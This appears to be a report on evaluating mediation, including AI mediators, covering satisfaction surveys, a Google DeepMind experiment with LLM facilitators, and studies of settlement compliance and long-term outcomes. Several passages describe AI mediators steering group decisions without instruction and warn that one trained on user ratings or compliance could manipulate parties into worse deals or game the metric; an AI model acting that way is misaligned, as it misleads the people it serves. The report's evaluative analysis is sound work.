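Most people rate mediation favorably, whoever runs it. When participants nearly always rate the judge as fair, as in Maricopa County, even a much better mediator could hardly raise the score. The unhappy minority's answers are more informative, so a court that wanted to improve might start with the participants who did not report being free of pressure to settle.

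Whether people settled also affects how they rate the mediation. Resolution Systems Institute describes a study of compulsory custody mediation in York County, Pennsylvania, where 301 parents and other litigants filled in a form after the session and received another six to nine months later. They were satisfied overall, but their satisfaction depended significantly on whether they had reached an agreement.

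The link between settling and satisfaction can distort comparisons between mediators. Suppose two mediators treat everyone equally well, but people who settle give an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 and people who don't give 3.5. A mediator who settles 80% of cases will average 4.3 and one who settles 40% will average 3.9, so the survey partly measures the settlement rate again. This may also explain why people ordered into mediation by a court gave lower ratings than volunteers, since they settled less often. Reporting ratings separately for cases with and without an agreement helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem, because the mediator influences which cases settle.

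People also have little to compare their mediation with, so they judge it against their expectations. A tenant with one deposit dispute meets one mediator and can't know what another would have done. In the recycling exercise, students' feelings about the terms correlated at .76 with whether the result was better or worse than they had expected. If people expect little from an AI mediator, a mediocre one could get excellent ratings.

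Experienced users can compare mediations, but they often have different goals from mediators. The American Bar Association Section of Dispute Resolution's *Task Force on Improving the Quality of Mediation* (2007), which studied private civil cases, surveyed some of these users. Of the respondents, 82% had attended more than 30 mediations, and nearly all were lawyers. Giving the parties a chance to tell their stories and feel heard was a goal in about half or more of their cases for 92% of mediators, but for only 43% of users. The task force treated users' opinions as informative but not conclusive.

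Survey results can also depend on who fills in the form. In the study of civil cases under court orders, the parties thought mediation saved time, while their lawyers thought it made cases take longer. A provider that surveys only the lawyers who chose its AI mediator may learn little about what their clients thought.

### Whether good feelings predict anything

Still, there are good reasons to keep asking participants these questions. Being ignored or bullied is bad for people even if the terms turn out well, and nobody can tell from the contract whether it happened. There is also evidence that how people feel after a negotiation predicts some of their later behaviour better than the economic result does.

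The most detailed figures come from the recycling exercise. Weeks afterwards, the students rated their partners as possible teammates for another exercise, which counted towards their grades. The researchers used a regression to separate the effect of subjective value (the inventory score) from the effect of points. A student whose subjective value was one standard deviation higher rated the partner .42 standard deviations higher as a teammate. For points, the figure was .05, which is indistinguishable from zero. On questions about staying in professional contact, the figures were .55 for subjective value and −.18 for points, though the second was not statistically significant.

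These effects are fairly strong for a questionnaire, but even the full regression, which also included the partner's feelings and points, explained only 15% of the variation in teammate ratings and 30% of the variation in the answers about professional contact.

A later study, *Getting Off on the Right Foot* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff, 2009), followed people who had negotiated job offers. Higher subjective value predicted more satisfaction with the job and the pay a year later, and less intention to leave. The offer's economic value had no apparent effect on any of these. In *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), people negotiated twice. Those who felt better after the first round got better results in the second, both for themselves and jointly with their partner, even after the researchers controlled for the first round's economic results.

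Vanderbilt Owen Graduate School of Management's *On the Wrong Foot* describes a similar finding by another research group, from a survey of 68 business graduates. Most had negotiated their current jobs a year or two before. Those who felt they had been treated unjustly in the negotiation had a stronger wish to leave, after controlling for their satisfaction with the deal. But they reported on the negotiation and their current feelings in the same survey, and someone who has come to dislike an employer may well remember the hiring process as worse than it was. The study of job offers by Curhan's group avoids this problem because the researchers measured subjective value a year before the job attitudes.

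Becker and Curhan found that people who felt proud after one negotiation did worse in the next if it was with someone new. They studied undergraduates in a laboratory and shipping company employees who negotiated fuel prices. The effect was gone by the following day, according to MIT News' *When negotiating, pride goeth before destruction*. This is a reason to report the inventory's four scores separately, because a total score combines feeling competent as a negotiator with trusting the other party, and only trust seems likely to help an agreement last.

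None of these studies involved a mediator, and unlike the research that followed up disputes in Buffalo, none measured whether people carried out their agreements. They mostly show that people who feel good about a negotiation are willing to deal with the same person again. That is valuable for two companies with other projects together, but it matters less to a tenant who has already moved out and mainly wants to receive the money.

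Participants can also give high ratings to a mediation that left them with bad terms. *Parallel and Divergent Predictors of Objective and Subjective Value in Negotiation* distinguishes conditions that improve both the economic result and people's feelings about it from conditions that improve one at the expense of the other. A mediator could therefore raise its ratings by making people feel better about worse deals. This could happen without anyone intending it if a developer trained an AI mediator on its users' ratings.

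### Google DeepMind's charity experiment

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested how well participants' opinions of an AI mediator match what it does. Groups of three strangers decided how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. The paper calls its AI systems facilitators, but they fit the definition of an AI mediator because they steered the group towards an agreement.

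Each group did three rounds of about 15 minutes, with three of the charities in each. Members first decided privately what percentage each charity should get, then discussed it by text chat for five minutes, and then privately chose percentages again. The group's decision was the average of the three final allocations. Groups that agreed more had more influence on where the $7,200 went, so everyone had a reason to compromise.

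Two studies had 879 participants in total (846 different people, because a few took part twice). In the first, 204 people tried three AI models, each given the same short instruction to help the group reach a consensus. In the second, 675 people had one round with no mediator and two with differently instructed versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. One version summarised the discussion, while the other looked for specific problems, such as one person staying silent or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and stepped in when it detected one.

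The researchers measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much the members disagree about each charity with how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all their percentages at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the average squared difference between two percentages. The researchers converted α to a score with the formula (300α + 100) / 4 and limited it to the range 0 to 100. If the three members choose 50/30/20, 40/40/20 and 60/20/20, α is 0.70 and the group scores 78. If they all choose the same unequal split, the group scores 100.

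The measure can give a misleadingly low score when a group divides the money almost equally. If each member gives 34% to a different charity and 33% to each of the other two, α is −0.33 and the score is 0, the lowest possible, even though members differ by at most one percentage point on any charity. However, the researchers also used simpler measures, such as the distance between members' allocations, and the differences between conditions were small on those too.

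The main results of the second study were:

| | No mediator | Summarising AI | Problem-spotting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Gain | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Satisfied with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard and understood (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from people, per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
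| Inequality in messages between members | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words from the AI, per round | 0 | 186 | 120 |

Talking helped a great deal, but neither AI mediator increased the gain significantly. The paper describes the effects of facilitation as consistently positive, though the gain was smaller with the problem-spotting version than with no mediator. With the summarising version, it was 2.9 points larger than with no mediator. Treating the conditions as separate groups gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +9 for this difference, so a modest benefit is still possible.

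There was also little room for improvement, because the median group scored 100 without a mediator. The participants had no history with each other, had none of their own money at stake, and all had the same information. Parisi and colleagues accept that an AI might help more where people have a real conflict of interest. They did not test a human mediator, so the experiment can't show how one would have compared with the AI.

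#### What participants preferred

At the end of the second study, participants preferred the rounds with an AI mediator by a statistically significant margin. People who liked the summarising version most often praised its recaps, and those who liked the problem-spotting version praised its questions.

The preference for having a mediator may be weaker than it sounds. Two of the three rounds had one, so someone choosing at random would pick a mediated round two-thirds of the time. Of the explanations people gave for preferring the round without a mediator, 239 mentioned that the group already agreed. If each came from a different person, those people alone make up 35% of the participants. But people who cared more about the result were less likely to prefer having no mediator (a correlation of −.32), which is encouraging for real disputes.

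The table also shows that rating scales can miss preferences. Average satisfaction with the outcome was 4.5 in all three conditions, even though participants had preferences when asked to choose. They could choose because they had tried all three, which users of a real mediation service usually haven't. Parisi and colleagues add that some of the preference may be due to novelty and may wear off.

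In the first study, people preferred the Gemini and GPT-5 mini models to Claude 4.5 Haiku. On a 5-point scale for how much the AI had helped the group's productivity, they gave Gemini 4.1, GPT-5 mini 4.2 and Haiku 3.1. But groups with Haiku had the largest average gain in consensus, 27.9 points, compared with 26.2 for Gemini and 17.3 for GPT-5 mini, though those differences may be due to chance. Haiku wrote 226 words per round, while the other two each wrote more than 500, so the ratings matched the amount of AI writing more closely than the gain in consensus.

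#### Where the money went

The mediators changed some decisions without changing how much people agreed. In the second study, the Global Fund for Women's share of a round's budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting mediator than with no mediator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one.

The researchers did not instruct either version to favour a charity, and they told the summarising one not to suggest allocations. They think the mediators influenced people by repeating what members had proposed. When an AI restates one person's unusual split in clear numbers, the others may treat it as the natural starting point.

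A transcript from the first study shows how this could happen. One member had given 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to a charity for orphans. Another had split everything between the animal charities but was happy to change. The AI repeated both proposals and pointed out that the second might leave the orphans with nothing. After the first member offered to go along with that split, the AI asked the group to confirm 50/50/0, and all three did. It also asked whether anyone wanted to keep a small amount for the orphans, so it wasn't simply pushing one answer, but most of the discussion was about the extreme split.

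The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not designed the study around it. Both shifts were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on their exact size.

#### Whether people were more included

Many participants who preferred an AI mediator said it was more inclusive, for instance because it made sure everyone was heard. Yet the number of messages each participant sent was about as unequal with a mediator as without, and participants sent slightly fewer messages overall. The summarising AI wrote 59% of all the words in its rounds. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

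That may be too strong. Message counts are a crude measure of inclusion, because a quiet person may gain some influence when the AI repeats their one suggestion to the group. It also isn't clear that people felt more included overall. Participants were all asked directly in the survey whether they felt heard, and they felt, if anything, slightly less heard with an AI mediator. The impression that they felt more included comes from the reasons people gave for liking a mediator, and those who disliked it had no reason to mention inclusion. The paper's abstract also reports greater trust in the process, but no survey question was about trust.

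Some of the people with the worst experience may be missing from these figures. The researchers recruited 1,054 participants but excluded a whole group if any member left during a round, so the averages don't include anyone who quit because the AI annoyed them.

### Questions for an AI mediator's users

An evaluator could learn most of what participants can tell from a short set of questions:

| Question | When to ask |
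|---|---|
| Did the mediator understand what matters to you, and what did it get wrong? | Before the parties see a proposal |
| Has the process been fair so far? | Before the parties see a proposal |
| Did the mediator press you to accept, and did the other party? | After the final vote |
| Did you feel free to say no? | After the final vote |
| How satisfied are you with the terms, for yourself and compared with what the other party got? | After the final vote |
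| Did the other party take your concerns seriously, and would you deal with them again? | After the final vote |

Asking participants about fairness before they see a proposal keeps the outcome from influencing their answers. This is hard in human mediation, where offers come up throughout the conversation, but easy for a system like Adri that finishes a private chat before it proposes anything. People who never reach an agreement, including those who stop replying, should get the same questions. The evaluator should publish the share of people who gave the lowest ratings alongside the average.

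An overall satisfaction score adds little to these answers. Asking participants whether the AI was better than a human mediator is worthwhile only if they have used both. For everyone else, the evaluator can randomly assign disputes to an AI or a human mediator and compare the ratings.

Evaluators need other evidence for what participants can't see. An expert who knows both sides' priorities can judge whether the terms were good, and the transcript shows who spoke and whether the AI represented them accurately. Steering is harder to detect because each group sees only its own discussion. Parisi and colleagues found the shift away from the Global Fund for Women by comparing the average decisions of many groups with and without a mediator. A provider that gives every user the same AI mediator would have no groups without one to compare, and surveying users carefully wouldn't fix that.

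## Checking whether the parties carry out the terms

A landlord who agrees to return £300 may pay on time, pay half of it or never pay. For the tenant, that largely decides whether the mediation was worth attending. In *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, Wissler (1995) interviewed litigants from four courts around Boston, and 84% of the plaintiffs said getting the money was an important goal. Plaintiffs who had received a larger share of it felt more strongly that the dispute was really settled (a correlation of .77).

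### Finding out who has paid

Most researchers ask the parties. In *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, McEwen and Maiman (1984) asked plaintiffs in Maine whether the defendant had paid all, some or none of the money, and whether the defendant had met any other conditions. In 12% of cases they used the defendant's answer instead, either because they could not interview the plaintiff or because the defendant had answered several weeks after the plaintiff and had paid in the meantime.

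When both parties answered, their reports matched in 91% of cases in Maine and 85% in Boston. Nearly all the mismatches arose because the debtor paid between the two interviews, not because debtors exaggerated. Interviewing both parties on the same day would remove most of the disagreement.

The match was probably this good because nearly all the terms were about money. McEwen and Maiman contrast a promise to pay $100 within two weeks with a promise never to insult a neighbour again. Someone who breaks the second promise can sincerely say that the remark wasn't an insult, in which case the two sides' reports will differ no matter how carefully researchers time the interviews.

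Payment records would be better than the parties' memories, but the Boston courts didn't keep any. Court files do show when a party comes back to complain. Researchers in Maryland used them to count enforcement actions, in which one party returns to court to make the other carry out an agreement or judgment. Files cost little to search and cover people who would never answer a survey. But researchers can't tell from them whether a creditor was paid in full or gave up, since neither creditor returns to court.

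Researchers also have to decide how to score partial payment. Resolution Systems Institute's *District Court, Small Claims Division Mediation in Michigan* summarises a 2004 survey of 600 plaintiffs. In that survey, 79% of mediated cases led to full or partial payment, compared with 56% of other cases. That measure counts a defendant who paid $20 of a $2,000 debt the same as one who paid everything.

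Separating full from partial payment helps, but it can be unfair to payment plans. Suppose the landlord agrees to pay the £300 in six monthly instalments of £50, and a researcher calls after ten weeks. The landlord has paid £100 and is exactly on schedule, but the researcher would record partial compliance. McEwen and Maiman acknowledge that they probably misclassified some cases in this way. A fairer score is:

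compliance to date = amount paid so far / amount due by that date

The landlord scores 100% on this measure but only 33% as a share of the whole debt. An evaluator should report both figures, since a plan can be on schedule at ten weeks and still fail in the fifth month.

### The Maine study

Several small claims courts in Maine began offering mediation in 1977, at first with humanities academics as volunteer mediators. The courts handled claims of up to $800. Sessions usually took 20 to 40 minutes, with both parties in the room throughout, and about 35% ended without an agreement. When the parties agreed, a judge reviewed the terms and entered them as the court's judgment. Mediated agreements therefore had the same legal force as judges' decisions, so any difference in compliance between the two can't be because one was easier to enforce.

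McEwen and Maiman sampled 403 contested cases from six courts in 1979 and 1980. They interviewed at least one party in 97% of the cases, usually four to eight weeks after the court date. If the defendant had not paid in full by then, they telephoned again, between 6 and 18 months after the case ended. In 316 cases the defendant owed something, and by the last interview the results were:

| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full | Paid in part | Paid nothing |
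|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in mediation | 114 | 80.7% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Agreement without a mediator | 29 | 48.3% | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Judgment after mediation failed | 36 | 61.1% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| Judgment without mediation | 137 | 44.5% | 20.4% | 35.0% |

Defendants were nearly twice as likely to pay in full after mediation as after going straight to a judge. The rate was higher after mediation for both businesses (90% versus 59%) and individuals (73% versus 36%).

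Willingness to mediate evidently made little difference to whether defendants paid in full. This matters because the courts didn't assign cases at random, which could have created a selection effect. In 41% of the cases, the parties reported having no choice, because the judge sent them to mediation or no mediator was available. Defendants paid 78% of mediated agreements in full when the court had imposed mediation and 82% when the parties had chosen it. They paid 44% of judgments in full when the parties had no choice and 45% when the parties had turned mediation down.

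People who reach an agreement might have paid anyway. To test this, we can count everyone who tried mediation, including those who failed to agree and went on to a judge. Of these defendants, 114 of 150 (76%) paid in full, more than 30 percentage points above the group that never mediated. This comparison leaves out defendants who won at trial and so owed nothing, and it can't rule out differences between the courts. Even so, it is good evidence that something about mediation in Maine led to more payment.

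### Consent and the terms of the agreement

McEwen and Maiman argue that defendants are more likely to carry out a settlement because they consented to it. A defendant who settles could have refused, even if refusing would have been difficult, and so bears some responsibility for the result. Breaking the agreement means going back on a promise, which is embarrassing and hard to reconcile with seeing oneself as honest. In Maine, the mediator and the other party had also seen the defendant agree. A judge's order creates none of these pressures, though people may obey it out of respect for the court or fear of punishment.

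Defendants' views on fairness fit this explanation. Of those who settled but thought the terms unfair, 75% paid in full, compared with 63% of those who lost before a judge but thought the decision fair. Having agreed to the terms seems to have mattered more than thinking them fair, which is a warning for anyone who relies on endorsement. However, the researchers asked about fairness weeks after the case, so some people may have changed their minds after paying.

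Mediation also produced terms that were easier to carry out. Immediate payment or instalments were included in 58% of mediated and negotiated settlements, compared with 27% of judgments. Immediate payment matters most, since a defendant who pays on the spot can't later forget or run out of money. Defendants paid 98% of settlements in full when payment was immediate.

Across all cases, defendants paid 74% of mediated and negotiated settlements in full, compared with 48% of judgments. Excluding cases with immediate payment gives a fairer comparison. The figures are then 61% and 44%, so the gap falls from 26 points to 17.

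In a regression that held the other features of the case constant, each additional $100 owed reduced the chance that the defendant would pay anything by about two percentage points. Instalments made defendants more likely to start paying but less likely to finish. Defendants complied fully in all 14 cases where the plaintiff also took on an obligation, as when a contractor suing for payment for a swimming pool agrees to repair it.

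With all these features held constant, a judgment instead of a settlement still lowered the chance of paying anything by 11 percentage points in an otherwise average case. The unadjusted gap was about 25 points, so the terms and the kind of defendant may account for roughly half of it. Among defendants who had paid something, those who had settled were not significantly more likely to finish paying.

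Consent therefore seems to get people to start paying and to have less to do with whether they finish. The 29 cases that settled without a mediator also suggest this, since those defendants had consented too and most paid something, but fewer than half paid in full. They may just have had more to pay, though, because negotiated settlements averaged 77% of the claim and mediated ones 55%.

Mediated settlements were also smaller than judgments, which averaged 80% of the claim. Multiplying each average by its rate of full payment suggests that plaintiffs collected roughly 44% of their claims after mediation and 38% after a favourable judgment. Including partial payments would narrow this gap, while including plaintiffs who lost at trial would widen it. Plaintiffs probably still collected a larger share through mediation, but by a much smaller margin than the compliance rates suggest.

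### Vidmar's objection

Vidmar (1984), in *The Small Claims Court*, offered a different explanation after studying a court in Ontario. Some defendants arrive already accepting that they owe part of the money, which Vidmar called admitted liability. For example, a plaintiff may claim $750 from someone who admits owing $500, so only $250 is in dispute. Such defendants are easier to settle with, and they may also pay more readily because they felt obliged to pay before mediation. If so, mediation gets credit for payments that result from the kind of defendant it attracts.

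McEwen and Maiman (1986), in *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome*, broke down Vidmar's own figures. These are the shares of Ontario defendants who paid at least something:

| Defendant's position before the hearing | After mediation | After judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted owing part | 93% of 30 | 84% of 17 |
| Denied owing anything | 100% of 8 | 48% of 29 |
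| Both groups | 95% of 38 | 61% of 46 |

Vidmar was right that the defendants in the two columns differed. Most of those who settled in mediation had admitted owing part of the claim, while most of those who went to judgment had denied everything. If the judgment column had the same mix as the mediation column, about 76% of its defendants would have paid something, instead of 61%, and the gap would be 18 points instead of 34. Admitted liability may therefore explain a little under half of the difference in Ontario, though the estimate is very rough because the groups are so small.

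The objection is weaker for Maine. Almost every contested case in the Ontario court went through a mediation hearing first, so the cases that reached a judge were the ones that had failed to settle. Many of the Maine cases went straight to trial because no mediator was available, regardless of how much the defendant admitted owing. McEwen and Maiman also followed up a newer sample of Maine cases about 18 months after the court date. Among defendants who had paid something, 84% of those who had mediated paid before the plaintiff took further legal action, compared with 51% of those who had a judgment against them. In Ontario, admitted liability made no difference to whether people paid voluntarily.

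Vidmar (1987), in *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes*, replied with a reanalysis that included cases settled after the hearing as well as during it. Admitted liability was a slightly better predictor than mediation of whether the parties compromised or one side got everything (.22 against .17, where 0 means no association). That result does not cover payment, and Vidmar accepted that neither data set could settle that question, because the Ontario sample was too small and the Maine researchers had not recorded what defendants admitted.

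The same reply contains a better argument against consent as the explanation. Vidmar's team watched 204 mediation hearings and heard the officials running them tell defendants, sometimes bluntly, that they needed to pay and what could happen if they didn't. In 73 trials, the team never heard a judge discuss payment. Some of mediation's advantage may therefore come from discussing when and how the defendant will pay, which a judge could do just as well.

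### The Boston comparison

Wissler's study was designed to separate the effect of mediation from the effect of the cases. It compared people who had settled in mediation, people who had failed to settle and then had a trial, and people who had only a trial. Wissler also asked defendants how much they had admitted owing before court. The interviews took place 6 to 12 weeks after the court date, and all the payments had come before any further court action:

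| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full | Paid in part | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in mediation | 56 | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Judgment after mediation failed | 38 | 71% | 8% | 21% |
| Judgment without mediation | 55 | 60% | 9% | 31% |

The large difference in Maine almost disappeared in Boston. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between mediation and trial alone runs from about −16 to +20 points, so mediation could still have a moderate advantage there, but not one as large as Maine's 36 points.

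Most of the change came from the trial cases. At the first Maine interviews, held at about the same stage, 35% of defendants who went straight to trial had paid in full, compared with 60% in Boston. The Boston figure may be too high, because only 36% of people with trial cases completed an interview in two of the courts and 16% in the other two, compared with at least 60% in the mediated groups. Wissler replies that unpaid plaintiffs might be especially keen to complain to an interviewer, and that payment rates were also high after failed mediation, where the response rate was normal.

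The early interviews may also have made mediation look worse than it was. Of the mediated agreements, 38% had a payment schedule, compared with 8% of the judgments, and some instalments would not have been due by the time of the interview.

Wissler's Boston study supports half of Vidmar's argument about admitted liability. Defendants who went straight to trial were much less likely to have admitted owing part of the claim (11%) than those who settled in mediation (38%). But Wissler found no relationship between what defendants had admitted and whether they paid or how obliged they felt to pay. This analysis covered fairly few defendants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

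But the terms mattered in both places. Boston defendants paid a larger share when they owed less money (a correlation of −.39) and when the sum was a smaller part of the original claim (−.36). Instalments again made people more likely to pay something and less likely to pay everything. Compliance was not significantly related to how fair or satisfying defendants found the process or the outcome. McEwen and Maiman had found that defendants who thought the outcome fair were more likely to pay something, so the evidence on fairness is mixed, although the evidence on small sums is consistent.

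### Court records in Missoula

Flynn and Kirgis, in *The Efficacy of Mandatory Mediation in Courts of Limited Jurisdiction*, used court files instead of interviews. They went through every case filed in the Justice Court of Missoula County, Montana, from 2019 to 2023 and found 358 that had gone to mediation, which the court requires before a trial. Three-quarters of those were eviction cases.

About 55% of the cases ended in an agreement, but only about 40% reached an agreement that lasted without the court having to step in again, so roughly 72% of the agreements held. If a court with these results published only its settlement rate, readers would not know that more than a quarter of its agreements had failed.

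This 72% isn't comparable with the 81% in Maine. Flynn and Kirgis counted an agreement as successful if the file showed nothing further, or only a request by the plaintiff to dismiss the case. A case in which the landlord gave up on the unpaid rent would therefore count as a success. The error can also go the other way, because some landlords' lawyers don't let the mediator report a settlement until the tenant has done everything required, so those cases look as if they never settled. The study also had no comparison group of judgments, so it can't show whether mediation improved compliance.

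Flynn and Kirgis, who have mediated in this court, report that mediators often failed to tell people they could leave without a penalty. They suspect that some tenants therefore agreed to terms they couldn't meet. This is consistent with McEwen and Maiman's theory, which requires that people know they can refuse.

The result most relevant to AI mediators is that agreements reached over video calls held less often than those reached in person. Of 107 Zoom mediations, 53 produced an agreement, and 32 of those agreements (60%) held, compared with about three-quarters of the in-person agreements. The video call may not be the cause, because the court switched to fully remote mediation early in the pandemic, around the time a national freeze on evictions began.

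### Checking agreements reached with an AI mediator

An AI mediation provider could measure compliance more cheaply than any of these researchers did. The software already has the terms and a way to contact both parties, so it can send each of them the same question on the day after a deadline. How well this works depends on what they agreed:

| Term | Cheapest reliable check |
|---|---|
| Pay £300 by 1 June | A payment record, or the same question to both parties on 2 June |
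| Pay £50 a month for six months | A payment record each month, scored against the amount due |
| Repair the faulty pool | A question to both parties, with photographs or an inspection if they disagree |
| Treat each other with respect | Repeated interviews with both parties, who may sincerely disagree |

An AI mediator that asks for an amount and a date while drafting makes the agreement easier to check, and perhaps easier to keep. But a developer who trained it to maximise compliance would also teach it to propose small sums payable at once. It might also avoid promises about behaviour, even in a dispute between neighbours that is entirely about behaviour. Reporting how much of the original claim each claimant has received by a fixed date, including in disputes that ended in impasse, would reveal the preference for small sums but not the avoidance of promises about behaviour.

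A fair comparison needs similar cases. In Maine, businesses paid more reliably whoever decided the case, so an AI that handles companies' unpaid invoices will have better compliance than a human who mediates between former flatmates. The evaluator should record the amount claimed, who owes it, and how much that person accepts owing. A system such as Adri can ask about the last of these privately before it makes a proposal. Asking early is important because plaintiffs and defendants in Boston, interviewed weeks later, agreed only 67% of the time on how much the defendant had admitted.

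An AI mediator's users might pay more often only because it proposes immediate payment. The evaluator should credit the AI for this benefit by comparing all similar cases, whatever the terms of their agreements. Comparing only agreements for similar sums on similar schedules then shows whether anything else about the mediation makes people more likely to pay. If nothing else does, a court could get the same benefit by adding a payment date to its standard form.

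Researchers should compare an AI mediator that works by private chat with human mediators who work remotely as well as with those who meet people in person. The Maine defendants made their promises face to face, in a courthouse. Someone who accepts a proposal on a phone, without speaking to the other party, has also consented but may feel less embarrassed about not paying.

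## Going back months and years later

A dispute over a debt ends once the debt is paid, but neighbours who argue about noise, or separated parents who share a child, have to live with their agreement and with each other for years. An evaluator usually has only the scores from the day of the mediation. The study that most directly tested whether those scores predict how things stand a year later found that they did not.

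### Early and lasting success in Buffalo

In *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, Pruitt and colleagues (1993) followed 73 cases from a community mediation centre in Buffalo, New York. In each case, one person (the complainant) had brought a complaint against another (the respondent). Each case had a single session of about 75 minutes, which the researchers recorded, coding what everyone did. They interviewed both sides straight afterwards and telephoned them four to eight months later.

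Short-term success meant that the parties reached an agreement, were satisfied with it and achieved their goals. Long-term success meant that they kept to the agreement, got on better and had no new problems. The researchers found no correlation between the two. Agreements that achieved the parties' goals worked no better in the long run than agreements that didn't, and clear, feasible terms made no difference either.

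The way the session had gone did predict long-term success, but only for certain people and outcomes:

| What happened in mediation | What the complainant reported months later |
|---|---|
| The parties worked on a solution together (joint problem solving) | Better relations with the respondent |
| The respondent thought the mediation was fair | Compliance, better relations and no new problems |
| The respondent thought all the problems had come out | Compliance, better relations and no new problems |

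The results on fairness are more convincing than most survey findings because one person's opinion predicted another person's report. If the same people had supplied both, a few who rate everything highly could have produced the correlation. The respondent's opinion probably matters because the respondent is usually the one who has to change. A complainant can feel heard and still have no control over the neighbour's music. Pruitt and colleagues conclude that mediators should pay particular attention to the respondent. An AI mediation provider that averages ratings across all users would lose sight of respondents' opinions, and one that surveys only the person who opened the case would never collect them.

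In the Boston small claims courts, by contrast, defendants' compliance was not significantly related to how fair they found the process. The difference may come from what people had promised. Most Boston defendants only had to pay money, whereas someone who has promised to treat a neighbour better has to keep choosing to do it, and resentment about the mediation could make them less willing.

A companion study, *Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation* (1992), also covered 73 hearings, probably the same ones, and examined success on the day. Joint problem solving helped too. Success was less likely when the parties were hostile or when the case centred on intangible issues, such as respect. Mediators did better when they showed empathy, structured the discussion and prompted the parties to think. Reassuring people, displaying expertise, keeping order, criticising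 and asking embarrassing questions either made no difference or were associated with less success.

Joint problem solving predicted both success on the day and, for complainants, better relations months later. That makes it a promising early sign, since an evaluator can look for it in a transcript right away. But it may not have caused the better relations. The 1992 researchers found more joint problem solving between people with a continuing relationship, and less where the conflict had already escalated. Some of the pairs who worked well together in the session would probably have got on better afterwards with any mediator.

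### What 73 cases can rule out

A finding of no correlation in 73 cases still leaves room for a useful one. To get a confidence interval for a correlation *r*, statisticians first convert it to a value *z*, which has a known standard error:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

With 73 cases, the standard error is 0.12, so if the observed correlation was exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from −.23 to +.23. But "no correlation" may mean only that the observed correlation was not statistically significant, in which case the true value could be as high as about .44. Researchers also lose touch with some people over several months, and every lost case widens the interval.

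Suppose that half of all agreements satisfy the parties on the day and half last. A correlation of .2 would then mean that 60% of the satisfying agreements last, compared with 40% of the others. That gap would matter to anyone choosing a mediator, but a study of 73 cases would miss it more often than not. The Buffalo results are therefore good evidence against treating satisfaction as a substitute for durability, since a correlation strong enough to justify that would have shown up, but they don't show that satisfaction is useless as a predictor.

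Another possible explanation for the result on clarity is that the centre's mediators wrote nearly all the agreements clearly, leaving too few vague ones for comparison. Because the researchers tested many possible predictors, a few of the positive findings could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the finding on the respondent's sense of fairness, which predicted all three long-term outcomes, although the same complainant's answers about compliance, relations and new problems probably overlap a good deal.

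### Twelve years after a custody dispute

The longest follow-up comes from a randomised trial of custody mediation in Charlottesville, Virginia. Emery (2012) describes the design in *Child Custody Mediation*, a set of workshop slides. All the families had asked for a contested court hearing, which put them among the most conflicted tenth of separating couples. Researchers randomly assigned 35 families to mediation and 36 to the usual legal process. The mediated families had an average of three two-hour sessions, co-mediated by a man and a woman.

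The two groups ended up with similar terms. Mothers had primary custody in most cases, and the groups did not differ in child support or in the number of days children spent with each parent. Joint legal custody, in which both parents share the major decisions, was more common after mediation but still unusual.

Twelve years later, Emery and colleagues surveyed 100 of the 142 parents, a high share after so long (*Child Custody Mediation and Litigation*, 2001). They also searched court records for changes to the agreements.

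| After 12 years | Mediation | Usual legal process |
|---|---|---|
| Non-residential parent saw the children at least weekly | 30% | 9% |
| Non-residential parent saw them once or not at all in the past year | 15% | 39% |
| Average number of changes to the agreement | 1.4 | 0.3 |

In groups this small, 30% and 9% are about eight and two families. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly zero to 40 percentage points, so the threefold difference is not a precise estimate of the effect. But other measures point the same way. Non-residential parents who had mediated were more likely to discuss problems with the other parent and to take part in decisions about the children, and this did not lead to more conflict. The groups did not differ in the mental health of parents or children.

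The terms were so similar that they probably don't explain the difference in contact. Emery credits the process instead, which fits the Buffalo finding that the quality of an agreement didn't predict how well it worked. *Divorce Mediation* (2005), a review of the same research, suggests several likely causes, including the call for parents to cooperate over the long run and the chance to address their emotions briefly. The trial can't separate their effects because every mediated family received all of them.

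In the slides, Emery also mentions an allegiance effect, meaning that people who believe in a treatment tend to get better results with it. Emery warns that "mediation" in some courts is an hour with an untrained worker. The Charlottesville results are not evidence that such a service works, whether a person or an AI provides it.

#### Satisfaction over time

Satisfaction fell in both groups over the 12 years, especially among fathers. Fathers who had mediated were still much more satisfied than those who had gone through the courts, while mothers' satisfaction differed little between the groups. Averaging over all parents would make the large difference among fathers look like a modest difference for everyone.

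The trial's earlier surveys had also asked parents how much they felt they had won. In the litigation group, the more one parent felt they had won, the less the other did (a correlation of −.47). In the mediation group, the two parents' answers tended to rise and fall together (+.33). An evaluator can calculate this correlation from any survey that both parties answer. Unlike the average rating, it shows whether one party tends to feel they won when the other doesn't.

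#### When a changed agreement is a success

Mediated families changed their arrangements more than four times as often as the others. *Child custody mediation and litigation* attributes most of the changes to greater cooperation and flexibility. A schedule that suits a child of four is unlikely to suit the same child at 14, and Emery describes a good parenting plan as a "living agreement". A provider that defined durability as "the original terms are still in force" would conclude from the same changes that mediation had failed.

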